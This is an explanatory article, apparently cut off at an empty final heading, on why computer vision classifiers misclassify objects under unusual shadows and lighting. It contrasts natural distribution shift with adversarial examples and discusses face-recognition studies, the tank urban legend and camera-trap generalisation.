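# Why computer vision systems misclassify objects under unusual shadows and lighting, and how this differs from adversarial examples

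## How light makes an image and what a classifier learns from it

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture one of a set of labels, such as "stop sign" or "school bus". It learns to do this from labelled photographs, and it can be highly accurate on new photographs that resemble them. It can also misclassify an ordinary object when the light changes, such as when a tree shades part of a road sign or a low sun shines into the lens. Researchers usually distinguish these errors from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered, by searching against a model, so that the model gets them wrong. Both kinds of error can involve a shadow on a sign, and the pictures may look much alike. They differ in how the picture came about, which affects how often to expect the error and whether anyone can cause it on purpose.

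### From light to pixel

A camera pixel records how much light arrives at one small spot on the sensor. In *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions*, Adelson (2000) describes that amount as the product of the scene's illumination, which is the light reaching a surface, and the object's reflectance, which is the share of that light the surface reflects. Typical black paint reflects about 5% of the light that reaches it, and typical white paint about 85%. In the same light, white paint therefore reflects about 17 times as much as black paint, but if the light on the white paint falls to a seventeenth, both reflect the same amount.

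For matte surfaces, which scatter light evenly in all directions, Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, split the illumination into two further factors:

pixel value ≈ reflectance × light strength × cos(angle of incidence)

The angle of incidence is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. Light that strikes head-on (0°) contributes fully, light at 60° contributes half as much, and light at 90° contributes nothing. The formula assumes a single distant light source, such as the sun, and real pictures fit it only roughly. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Light and Shading* (2017) also list nearby surfaces and the camera's gain and exposure as influences on a pixel.

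A pale wall with a reflectance of 0.8, in shade that gets 20% of the sunlight, reflects 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of full sunlight. A dark door with a reflectance of 0.16 that faces the sun directly reflects 0.16 × 1 = 0.16. The two pixels have the same value, so a program that has only that value cannot work out which surface it came from. Any number of other combinations of reflectance and lighting would also give 0.16.

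Adelson and Pentland use a story about a theatre workshop to show that whole pictures have the same problem. A customer brings in an image of a striped, folded sheet and asks for a real scene that looks like it. The painter would paint nine grey shapes on a flat sheet for $193. The lighting designer would project nine shaped spotlights onto a plain white surface for $278. The metalworker would cut and bend unpainted metal for $155, so that shading alone produces the image, but only when seen from exactly the right spot. A supervisor who combines the trades needs only three painted stripes and two folds, for $47, and this is the scene that people perceive. Adelson and Pentland admit that they picked the prices to get this result, but their conclusion doesn't depend on the prices. No calculation can recover light and reflectance from their product alone, so anyone who wants to separate them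 has to assume something about which scenes are likely.

Edwin Land and John McCann built into their 1971 Retinex model one such assumption, that gradual changes in brightness come from the light and abrupt ones from the surface. This works for flat patchworks of coloured paper under uneven light. It fails at the edge of a cube, where the light changes abruptly because the surface changes direction, and at the sharp edges of many shadows, as Kingdom (2008) points out in *Perceiving light versus material*. More recent programs still depend on such assumptions. *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors* (2025) assumes that surfaces are matte and that their reflectance is constant over whole regions, and combines this with the output of a neural network that has learnt to separate the two layers.

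### Five effects of light

"Bad lighting" covers several effects that alter a picture in different ways. Shading depends on the angle at which light hits a surface. A cast shadow appears where another object blocks the light source. Highlights appear on shiny or metallic surfaces, which reflect part of the light in one direction, as a mirror does. Coloured light is stronger at some wavelengths than at others. Saturation happens inside the camera, when a pixel reaches its maximum value and can no longer record differences in brighter light.

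The table applies each of these effects to a patch of black paint (reflectance 0.05) and a patch of white paint (0.85). Full sunlight counts as 1, the camera saturates at 1, and the strengths of the effects are invented round numbers.

| Condition | Black patch | White patch | White ÷ black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sun, head-on | 0.05 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Shading: surface turned 60° from the light | 0.025 | 0.425 | 17 |
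| Cast shadow that leaves 20% of the light | 0.01 | 0.17 | 17 |
| Orange light, blue channel at 40% | 0.02 | 0.34 | 17 |
| Highlight that adds 0.1 to both patches | 0.15 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Saturation: exposure 25 times too high | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shading and shadow multiply the brightness of both patches by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Kingdom describes this as a general property of illumination, which changes a surface's mean brightness but not its contrast. Black letters on a white sign, for example, keep their contrast in the shade. The border of a shadow causes problems because it adds an edge that isn't part of the object. If the shadow in the table covers only half of the white patch, brightness changes fivefold at the border, though the paint is the same on both sides. *ShadingNet* (2019), which describes a network for separating light from surface colour, also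 notes that strong shadows change pixel values drastically and that a program has to distinguish these changes from changes in reflectance.

Coloured light also multiplies a surface's reflectance, but with a separate factor for each colour channel. *Self-Supervised Intrinsic Image Decomposition Network Considering Reflectance Consistency* (2021) describes both this model and the simpler white-light model, which uses the same factor for red, green and blue. A grey surface that reflects 0.6 in every channel, under a lamp with strengths 1, 0.7 and 0.4, gives pixel values of 0.6, 0.42 and 0.24. A brown surface in white light can give the same values. The ratios between surfaces within each channel stay the same unless the lamp emits no light in that channel. If it emits no blue, for example, the blue channel is zero for every surface, and any difference between two objects in blue is lost.

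A highlight lowers contrast by adding light to what the paint reflects. A program that knew the added amount could subtract it, unless the highlight was strong enough to saturate the pixel. In the last row of the table, both patches have the value 1. Darkening the picture afterwards makes them the same grey, and no later processing can recover the difference. Dim light can also erase it. A camera with 256 evenly spaced brightness levels and unchanged exposure rounds both patches to zero once the light falls to a five-hundredth of its original level. Random sensor noise can hide small differences well before that, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists such noise as a typical fault of pictures taken in low light.

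Tests of vision software often simplify lighting. NRTK's *Extreme Illumination Simulation Module*, part of a toolkit for testing vision models, multiplies the brightness of the whole image by a single number, such as 0.15 to make it very dark or 3.5 to make it very bright. Its developers recommend it for early screening and state that it does not model the full physics of light. The module adds no shadow edges or highlights, so a model could pass this test and still fail on a half-shaded sign.

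The explanation for a classifier's error depends on whether the lighting destroyed information about the object or only changed it. If saturation or darkness has wiped out the object, no classifier can recover it from those pixels, however well trained. Most shadows, shading and coloured light leave the object recognisable, at least to people. If a classifier fails on those, the cause is what it has learnt.

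### Fitting a classifier to a training distribution

Training begins with a set of images and their correct labels. For each image a formula computes the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark study of training methods, write the quantity that ordinary training minimises as a plain average:

average loss = (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image n) ÷ n

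An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in many small steps that lower this average. The n images are a sample from the training distribution, which describes the range of possible images and how often each kind appears. Developers hope that a low average on the sample means a low average on the whole distribution, including images the model has never processed.

What a classifier learns depends heavily on how often each kind of lighting appears in its training data. If 1 training photograph in 1,000 shows its object half in shadow, a classifier that gets all of those wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Because correcting these errors would improve the average so little, training may use the model's capacity for more common images instead.

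The formula also has no term for reflectance or illumination, so the classifier can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the average loss, whether paint or light produced it. If nearly all photographs of mugs show them lit from above, the classifier can learn to recognise mugs partly by the bright rim and dark underside that this lighting produces. Adelson and Pentland's point applies here too, because a classifier also needs assumptions about likely scenes. It learns them from the training photographs rather than from written rules, so they are only as broad as the photographs are.

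Standard testing does little to expose this. As Hendrycks and Dietterich observe, most classifiers are scored on test images from the same distribution as the training images. If half-shaded objects are rare in the training images, the test will include few of them too.

### Natural distribution shift and adversarial examples

A natural distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier is trained on and the images it is used on, where nobody designed the difference to cause errors. The distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the rule that connects an image to its label, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a stop sign looks different at dusk, but the correct label is still "stop sign".

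Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, list lighting conditions among the things that can shift in this way. They call collections of unmodified photographs "natural" and tests in which a researcher alters existing images "synthetic". They use only collections whose labels people have carefully checked, so that an ideal classifier would lose little or no accuracy in moving from the old images to the new. This restriction matters for lighting because a wrong answer is poor evidence of a flaw in the classifier when a photograph is so dark that people can't name the object either.

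An adversarial example comes out of a calculation that resembles training in reverse. Training holds the images fixed and changes the model to lower the loss. The search for an adversarial example holds the model fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. With x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, which is the change made to the input, Zhang and colleagues write:

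δ* = the δ, among all allowed changes, that makes loss(x + δ, y) as large as possible

The words "among all allowed changes" matter because, without a limit, the search could replace the stop sign with a picture of a cat, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A common limit is a small maximum size for the change, so that people still recognise the original object. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), likewise describes making adversarial examples as an optimisation problem, with an objective (a wrong label) and often a constraint on how large or visible the change may be. Some searches use the model's internal parameters and follow its gradients to find tiny pixel changes. A black-box search uses only the model's outputs. The searcher submits an input, notes the answer and tries again.

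The definition of an adversarial example allows changes to the scene as well as to pixels. If we replace "x + δ" with "a photograph of the sign with the lamp at position p" and let p range over the places where a lamp could stand, the same maximisation yields lighting chosen by search. The resulting adversarial example is an unretouched photograph of an ordinary sign.

Hendrycks and Dietterich call adversarial perturbations "classifier-tailored", and the term also fits this case because the search returns the worst position for the model it ran against. Another model might classify the same photograph correctly. Dusk, by contrast, is not chosen to fool a particular model.

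### Average case and worst case

Average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers over conditions drawn at random. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that stay correct under the most harmful condition that a search has found in the allowed set. The two can differ widely. For example, if a lamp can stand in 200 positions around a sign and a classifier misreads the sign at exactly one of them, the average-case accuracy is 99.5%. But someone who can choose the position can put the lamp in the bad spot every time, so the worst-case accuracy on this sign is zero.

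A tester who draws 100 positions at random, with repeats allowed, has about a 61% chance of missing the one that exposes the fault. Testing every position in order finds it within 200 attempts and requires no knowledge of how the classifier works.

Nor does a better average guarantee a better worst case. Compare two classifiers on a large set of signs:

- Classifier A misreads every sign at 1 of the 200 positions. Its average error is 0.5% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%.
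- Classifier B reads nine signs in ten correctly at all positions and misreads the tenth at 40 of them. Its average error is 2%, four times as high, and its worst-case accuracy is 90%.

Which of the two measures is better depends on whether anyone is trying to cause errors. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that security depends on whether any harmful change exists, whereas safety and reliability depend on the proportion of changes that do harm, which need only stay below an acceptable level. He considers worst-case tests often unnecessary for a system that works among people who aren't trying to fool it.

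This is sensible as long as the tester has the frequencies right, which is hard to do for lighting. The 0.5% in the lamp example assumes that all 200 positions are equally likely. But a commuter who drives west past the same sign at the same hour meets nearly the same sun angle every clear evening for weeks. If the classifier fails at that angle, its error rate on that journey is close to 100%, even without an adversary. An average error rate always depends on the distribution of conditions, which someone also has to choose.

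A worst-case result reflects only the worst condition the search found, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether to train models for the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle. It describes adversarial training, which trains a model on examples found by searching for ones it currently gets wrong, as robust but too conservative. It proposes a compromise that tolerates errors on a small proportion of changes. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training usually gave better results under random changes than methods designed for such changes, even though it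 targets the worst case. However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Their experiments used small changes to pixel values, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to shadows or a low sun.

The pixels alone are not enough to distinguish natural distribution shift from an adversarial example. A branch and a piece of card can throw the same shadow on the same sign and produce the same image. The error is a case of natural distribution shift if the branch happened to grow there, but the image is an adversarial example if someone moved the card until the classifier failed. Classifying a case therefore requires knowing who or what selected the condition (the weather, a photographer, a tester who drew at random, or an optimiser that looked for errors) and whether the selection could change individual pixels, the surface of the object, or only the light that falls on it.

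Images can be selected to fool a model even when nobody has altered their pixels or the objects and lighting in the scene. Taori and colleagues count a collection called ImageNet-A among their natural shifts because it consists of unmodified photographs. But its creators built it by downloading a large number of pictures and keeping the ones that a particular classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong.

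## Faces and toys photographed under a moving lamp

A simple face-recognition program stores a photograph of each person, measures how much a new photograph differs from each stored one, and picks the closest. This works only if two photographs of the same person differ less than photographs of two different people. In the 1990s, researchers found that moving a lamp from one side of the face to the other was enough to violate this condition.

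### Comparing faces pixel by pixel

*Face Recognition* (Adini, Moses and Ullman, 1997) used photographs of 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches. The researchers took the pictures with a camera on a robot arm and kept each man's eyes and nose at the same marked positions, so that they could change one condition at a time. They photographed each man with a lamp to the left and with a lamp to the right. Other pictures showed him from 34° to the side, smiling, or with his eyes closed and mouth open.

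The researchers counted a face as missed if its two photographs under different lamps differed more from each other than from a photograph of somebody else. A comparison of raw pixel values missed all 25 faces. Moving the lamp changed each man's picture more than replacing him with any other man in the set did.

The usual remedy at the time was to convert each photograph into a form less affected by the light and compare the converted versions. Adini and colleagues tried 107 such conversions. These included edge maps, which mark abrupt changes in brightness; derivatives, which record how fast brightness changes from pixel to pixel; and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a chosen width and direction. Most of the conversions still missed more than half of the faces. The best missed 5 of the 25 and confused each of those with about 40% of the other men, so a few chance lookalikes can't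 explain the errors.

Moving a lamp changes the brightness of some parts of a face more than others, so taking derivatives of the image doesn't remove the effect. Subtracting neighbouring pixels removes only a constant added to all of them, and taking logarithms first removes only a factor common to all of them. Suppose that a man's two cheeks both have a reflectance of 0.5, and that one faces 45° to the left and the other 45° to the right. A lamp 45° to the left gives them pixel values of 0.5 and 0, and a lamp 45° to the right gives 0 and 0.5. No single number, added or multiplied, turns one picture into the other. The right correction at each point depends on the shape of the face, which the program doesn't have.

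The most successful filters responded to horizontal features. Eyebrows, eyes and mouths are mostly horizontal, and their edges come from differences in reflectance, which don't change when the lamp moves. However, the lamp in this experiment moved only sideways, which changes vertical features more than horizontal ones, so the same filters might do worse with a lamp that moves up and down. Filtering can also make it harder to match faces across expressions, since raw pixels matched every smiling face to its neutral version but one of the horizontal filters missed 34% of them.

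People did much better than the programs. In an earlier experiment with the same set of photographs, people who had learnt several of the faces identified them in new pictures more than 97% of the time. When the faces were upside down, they were right 89% of the time under new lighting. Adini and colleagues think the difference suggests that people compensate for lighting partly by using knowledge about faces, since simple filtering should work equally well either way up. The comparison with the programs is loose, because people learnt a few faces and then named them, whereas the programs ranked distances among 25 faces.

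### All the images of one object

Another approach is to work out how images of an object vary with the light. Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object*, treat an n-pixel image as a point in n-dimensional space and ask what shape the images of one object form there when only the lighting changes.

If lamp A alone produces one image of an object and lamp B alone produces another, both lamps together produce the sum of the two, pixel by pixel. Doubling a lamp's strength doubles every pixel value in its image. Scaling two images of the object by positive numbers and adding them therefore gives another possible image of the object. Mathematicians call a set with this property a convex cone. The argument works for any shape and any material, as long as the camera's pixel values are proportional to the light it receives and no pixel saturates.

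For a matte, convex object, a few photographs are enough to construct the whole cone. "Convex" here means that no part of the object can cast a shadow on another part, so a point is dark only if it faces away from the lamp. A single distant lamp then gives each pixel this value:

pixel value = max(b · s, 0)

Here b is a list of three numbers that combines the surface's reflectance and direction at that pixel, and s is a list of three numbers that combines the lamp's strength and direction. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Because three numbers describe the lamp completely, three photographs without shadows, taken with lamps in sufficiently different directions, determine the image under any other distant lamp. That image is a weighted sum of the three photographs, with negative values replaced by zero.

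For example, suppose the three photographs give one pixel the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and another the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A new lamp with weights 1, −1 and 0.5 gives the first pixel 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The second gets 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.2. The negative result means this part of the surface faces away from the new lamp, so its value is set to 0. The calculation does not require the positions of the original three lamps. The image under several lamps is the sum of the images under each lamp alone.

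Three photographs are not always enough, because a lamp can leave part of the visible surface dark. On a ball, this happens with any lamp that is not in the direction of the camera. Belhumeur and Kriegman say that such objects may need as many as five photographs. Faces are neither convex nor perfectly matte, but the researchers used six nearly shadow-free photographs of one face to generate new images with sharp shadows across the nose. These were demonstrations, and the paper includes no recognition test. In *From Few to Many*, Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman later used cones to recognise faces under varying light and from varying viewpoints.

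Belhumeur and Kriegman also suspected that most of a cone lies close to a space with only a few dimensions. They tested this on a tennis ball and the corner of a cardboard box. For both, the variation along successive dimensions fell by a factor of at least 100 within the first fifteen dimensions. So lighting affects a known object in a quite regular way, but a program needs several photographs of that object, or something equivalent, to work out the effect.

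### One surface that matches any two images

A classifier usually gets a single photograph of an object it has no model of. Ideally, it would compute a quantity from the photograph that stays the same under every lamp but differs between objects. *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, proves that no such quantity exists, even if all objects are matte and a single distant lamp lights the object in each picture. The paper extends conference work from 1998 and 2000.

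The proof takes any two images, such as a portrait of Anna (I) and a portrait of Ben (J), and constructs one object that could have produced both. With ρ for the reflectance at a pixel, n for the direction in which the surface faces, and s and l for the two lamps, the object has to satisfy two equations at every pixel:

I = ρ (s · n) and J = ρ (l · n)

Dividing one by the other removes the reflectance and leaves a condition on shape alone:

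(I l − J s) · n = 0

This is a differential equation that determines the surface's slope in a certain direction at each point. Following these slopes from one edge reconstructs the whole surface. Either of the original equations then gives the reflectance, and so the paint, at each point.

In the simplest case, Anna's lamp is far off to the right, level with the picture plane, and Ben's is directly behind the camera. The surface must then fall towards the right with a steepness of I/J, the pixel's brightness in Anna's portrait divided by its brightness in Ben's. (Chen and colleagues use the same two lamps as an example, but their printed equation contains a slip, so this value comes from their general formula.) If a pixel is 0.4 in Anna's portrait and 0.3 in Ben's, the surface drops by 4 units for every 3 units to the right. If it has no vertical tilt there, the cosine of the angle of incidence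 is 0.8 for Anna's lamp and 0.6 for Ben's. Paint with a reflectance of 0.5 then gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which match the two portraits. Because the surface falls from left to right everywhere, it casts no shadow on itself under either lamp. If some point would need a reflectance above 1, brighter lamps and darker paint produce the same pictures.

The finished object looks like Anna under one lamp and like Ben under the other. Any quantity computed from an image that doesn't change with lighting must therefore have the same value for both portraits. The portraits could be any two images, so the quantity has the same value for every image and can't be used to tell them apart.

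The proof assumes that brightness varies smoothly across both images and that no pixel is completely black. It holds for almost any pair of lamp directions. The main version ignores light that bounces between parts of the object. A second version includes this light, but only for quantities that change continuously with the image. An earlier proof by Moses and Ullman was easier to dismiss because it allowed objects made of separate patches floating in space. Chen and colleagues use only connected, smooth surfaces.

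The most important assumption is that an object may have any shape and any paint. The surface that resembles both Anna and Ben is an oddly painted slope, unlike anyone's head. Adini and colleagues had already pointed out that non-existence results for objects in general need not apply to a limited class such as faces. That seems right, but a program then has to get its knowledge of the class from somewhere. The theatre workshop in the previous section led to the same conclusion.

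### The direction of the gradient

Chen and colleagues respond to their proof by proposing a feature that usually stays the same when the lighting changes: the direction of the image gradient. At each pixel, the gradient is an arrow that points in the direction in which brightness increases fastest, and its length gives the rate of increase. Moving a distant lamp multiplies the brightness of a flat printed page by the same factor everywhere, which changes the length of the arrows but not their direction. On a plain mug, the arrows always lie across the mug's axis, although moving the lamp can reverse them. On other curved surfaces of one colour, they tend to follow the direction in which the surface bends most.

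To measure how reliable this is, the researchers photographed 20 objects, including a keyboard, cups, plants and folded cloth, under a dome with 64 flashes. From these 1,280 photographs they collected more than 20 million gradient samples. When they compared the same pixel under different flashes, the most common angle between the two arrows was close to zero. They then used how often each angle occurred to recognise faces. Their program compared a new photograph with each stored one, calculated how probable the angles between their arrows would be if both showed the same person, and chose the stored photograph with the highest probability.

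The test used 450 photographs of 10 people under 45 lighting directions, with one frontally lit photograph of each person for reference. When the lamp was between 50° and 77° from the camera's axis, the gradient method had an error rate of 1.4%. Correlation, a standard comparison of pixel values, had an error rate of 65.0% even with more reference photographs. An illumination cone made no errors when it included cast shadows, but its error rate was 9.3% without them. The test was small and easy, with only ten people in a fixed pose, and the gradient method treats neighbouring pixels as independent, which Chen and colleagues admit is wrong. Still, the frequencies it used came from keyboards and cups and worked on faces, so the regularity is not limited to one kind of object.

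The result also helps explain why edge maps did so poorly on the 25 men. Most edge detectors depend on the length of the arrows, which changes drastically as the lamp moves.

The proof also applies to a neural network that labels one photograph at a time, because such a network is a function of a single image. If the network labels one image "cat" and another "dog", some matte surface could produce both images, so the network's label for that surface would change with the lamp. More training data can't prevent this. But the proof is little help in predicting how often the network will misread real cats, because it concerns the worst case over all conceivable objects. Gradient direction is useful on average, across lamps and ordinary objects.

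A network can be accurate in practice by learning which combinations of shape, paint and light are common in its training photographs. If those photographs show the same things under many lamps, features that stay reliable when the lighting changes lower the average loss more than features that don't. With only one lighting setup, both kinds of feature may fit the photographs equally well, so training may not favor the kind that still works when the lamp moves.

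### Toys under six lightings

In *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this kind with small NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories: human figures, four-legged animals, aeroplanes, cars and trucks. The set shows each toy from 162 angles under each of six lightings. The researchers trained networks on 25 of the toys under one lighting, Light 0, and tested the networks on the other 25 under all six. The figures below are percentage accuracies averaged over six training runs. Random guessing would give about 20%.

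| Network | Light 0 (used in training) | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 | Light 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.4 | 82.2 | 46.4 | 86.2 | 58.8 | 79.5 |
| Standard with batch normalisation | 89.2 | 84.0 | 37.4 | 87.3 | 56.2 | 78.9 |
| One type of contrast filter | 91.0 | 90.6 | 62.5 | 87.3 | 61.8 | 81.6 |
| Two types of contrast filter | 93.3 | 90.9 | 56.7 | 91.2 | 61.9 | 88.2 |

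Even under Light 0 the standard network got 11.6% of the pictures wrong, because the test toys were new to it. The toys and angles were the same for all six lightings, so the differences between columns come from the light. The standard network's accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points under Light 3 but by 42 under Light 2. It averaged 70.6% over the five new lightings, but that average would be a poor guide for a camera used only under Light 2. The dataset dates from 2004, long before the networks existed, so nobody chose the lightings to defeat them. The errors are therefore a case of distribution shift, though in staged photographs.

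Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, worsened the result under Light 2. Dropout and a penalty on large parameters, two common methods for reducing overfitting, raised it to only 48.5%.

The contrast filters in the last two rows imitate cells in animals' visual systems. Each filter compares a small spot with its surroundings and gives zero if they are equally bright. One type responds to bright spots on a dark background, and the other to dark spots on a bright one. The network with one type is modeled on cells in the visual cortex, and the network with both types on cells in the retina. Babaiee and colleagues, who designed the version with both types, found that it did best under every lighting except Light 2.

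How much such filters help seems to depend on what has changed in the picture. In another test, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then swapped black and white. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 99.1% to 29.0%, but a network with both types of filter still reached 93.9%. The swap turns every bright spot into a dark one, so one type of filter detected what the other missed. New lighting changes shading and shadows in ways that depend on the toy's shape, and a simple exchange between two filters cannot undo that.

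Babaiee and colleagues report results only for networks trained under Light 0, so Light 2 may have been hard because it was unfamiliar or because it hid details that any network would need. Training and testing a network under Light 2 would help separate these explanations.

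## The tank story and camera traps: when light stands in for the label

In the toy experiment, every training photograph had the same lighting, so the light gave no clue to which toy was in the picture. In other collections, the lighting differs by class. If a photographer takes all the pictures of one class in the morning and all those of another in the afternoon, the direction of the shadows is enough to tell the classes apart. The classifier may then learn a rule about shadows instead of a rule about the objects, if the shadow rule is easier to fit.

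Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It works on the training images because the label happens to be linked to something else in them, and it fails on images where that link is broken. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that shortcut learning underlies many of deep learning's problems. They also point to related problems in comparative psychology and education, so the tendency may not be unique to machines.

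A lighting shortcut can cause errors even under familiar light. A network trained on many sunny and many cloudy pictures may still misclassify an object photographed in the weather that went with a different label during training.

### The network that learnt the weather

The best-known example is a story about tanks. In a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then trained the network on half of each set. It classified the other half perfectly but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learnt to tell cloud from sun. Testing on the other half could not expose this, because those pictures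 had the same link between tanks and weather.

The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they differ in nearly every detail. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks were photographed in sun and the empty woods under cloud. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. In another version, the tanks were on the range only in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch to photograph it empty, so the network relied on the angle of the shadows. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood depending on the version, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War of 1991.

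The US Army did sponsor work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on it at Philco-Ford in 1962–63 and published a paper in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. According to Branwen, neither the paper nor Kanal's recollections mention a failure. A 1962 report from the same line of research describes a contrast filter that discards overall brightness. The filter would still keep the edges of shadows, and shadows distinguished the sunny pictures in Dreyfus's version of the story, but the photographs appear to have similar lighting.

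The story may have started with an objection. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network trained to detect tanks. He had objected that the picture with tanks was sunny and the one without was cloudy, so the network might have learnt only to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked whether it had. Branwen suggests that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work and that people retelling the story turned Fredkin's objection into a finding. This is plausible, but the link between the talk and their work is conjecture.

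Jeff Kaufman looked into the story separately in *Detecting Tanks* and also thought someone had probably made it up. In 2017 he added the 1964 paper as a possible source. Neither he nor Branwen found a documented original, and Branwen concludes that the failure probably never happened.

Thomas Dietterich, co-author of the corruption benchmark mentioned earlier, has described a real case of the same mistake. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, so the classifier learnt to classify the images by the bubbles instead of the insects. Photographing the vials in random order would have kept the bubbles from matching the classes.

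Branwen argues that a modern network is unlikely to classify images by average brightness alone, because developers often brighten and darken training images at random and start from networks already trained on large, varied collections. This seems right for overall brightness, but random brightening does not move a shadow or turn a colour photograph into an infrared one.

### The swap test

To test for a shortcut, we need photographs in which the usual link between object and light is missing. In Yudkowsky's version of the tank story, the training set contains only two of the four possible combinations:

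| Photograph | In the training set? | Answer of a network that learnt tanks | Answer of a network that learnt weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | Yes | Tank | Tank |
| No tank, sunny | Yes | No tank | No tank |
| Tank, sunny | No | Tank | No tank |
| No tank, cloudy | No | No tank | Tank |

The two networks give the same answers on the combinations they trained on and opposite answers on the other two. A tester can change only the light by photographing the same tank in the same place on a cloudy day and a sunny one. If the answer changes, the network depends on the light. The tester can also change only the object by photographing the clearing under cloud, first with the tank there and again after it has been driven away. If the answer is still "tank", something other than the tank is producing it.

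A network that is merely confused by unfamiliar light could make all sorts of mistakes, but one that has learned a shortcut predictably gives each picture the label that went with its light in training. Anyone who knew about the link could get tanks past the network by waiting for sunshine, without having to search for inputs that fool the model.

A network can also use both the object and the light, so testers should compare its scores as well as its final classifications. Suppose a network adds 2 points for a tank and 1 point for cloud, and classifies a photograph as "tank" if it scores above 1.5. The four photographs in the table score 3, 0, 2 and 1, so the network classifies all four correctly. But if a bush that looks a little like a tank adds 0.6 points, the empty forest scores 1.6 under cloud and is misclassified as a tank, while in the sun it scores 0.6 and is still classified correctly.

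Covering part of a picture is an easier check. Branwen cites a 2017 demonstration by Henderson and Rothe in which covering the treads in a photograph of a tank affected a standard image classifier, but covering the sky did not. This suggests that the classifier didn't rely on the sky in that picture, though it could still have relied on how light fell on the tank, because shading and paint occupy the same pixels.

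The toy photographs in the previous section show every toy under every lighting condition, so researchers can swap the lighting for any toy. With rendered objects, they can also include every combination of object and lighting in the training data. This is harder with wild animals, because there are few daytime pictures of nocturnal species to compare.

### Animals at new camera locations

Camera traps are stationary cameras that biologists set up to take pictures when they detect heat or movement. At night, many use near-infrared light, which animals can't see. The resulting pictures are grey and lack the colour textures of daytime ones, as *The Potential of Diffusion-Based Near-Infrared Image Colorization* explains. Lighting can easily become linked to the label in camera-trap pictures. For example, *Comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained object detection for ecology* (2024) suggests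 that some species in its Australian pictures may have appeared only at certain times of day, with too few empty pictures from those times for comparison.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested how well animal classifiers work at new locations. They used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained on images from even-numbered days at ten locations, then tested on images from odd-numbered days at the same ten and on images from nine other locations. They used the twentieth location to decide when to stop training. Alternating the days kept the seasons the same in training and testing.

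The classifier was Inception-v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One version received whole images, and another received images cropped to a box around the animal. Because most camera triggers produced a short sequence of pictures, the researchers also counted how often the classifier got at least one picture in a sequence right. The figures are error rates, in percent, and exclude pictures without animals.

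| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06 | 41.04 |
| Whole image, best of the sequence | 14.92 | 28.69 |
| Box around the animal | 8.14 | 19.56 |
| Box, best of the sequence | 5.52 | 12.06 |

For single pictures, the error rate more than doubled at new locations, with or without the box. Species mix probably doesn't explain the increase, because it was similar overall in the two test sets. More pictures from the same cameras would not have helped much, since accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

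The background explains at most part of the gap. Cropping each image to the box around the animal removes most of the scenery and shrinks the gap from about 22 percentage points to 11. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the classifier's input, so not all of the improvement is due to the missing scenery. The remaining gap could come from light, camera angle, distance, the animal's pose or the vegetation inside the box.

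Beery and colleagues don't separate these causes. They count background and overall lighting together as the "environment", and they list illumination as one of six difficulties, alongside motion blur, small animals, occlusion, camouflage and unusual perspective. Their data include daytime and night-time pictures, but they report no separate error rates for the two. The experiment shows that the classifiers depended on something about the familiar locations. Each location had its own mix of species, so anything typical of a location, including its light, could have served as a clue to the label.

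### Deer by day and by night

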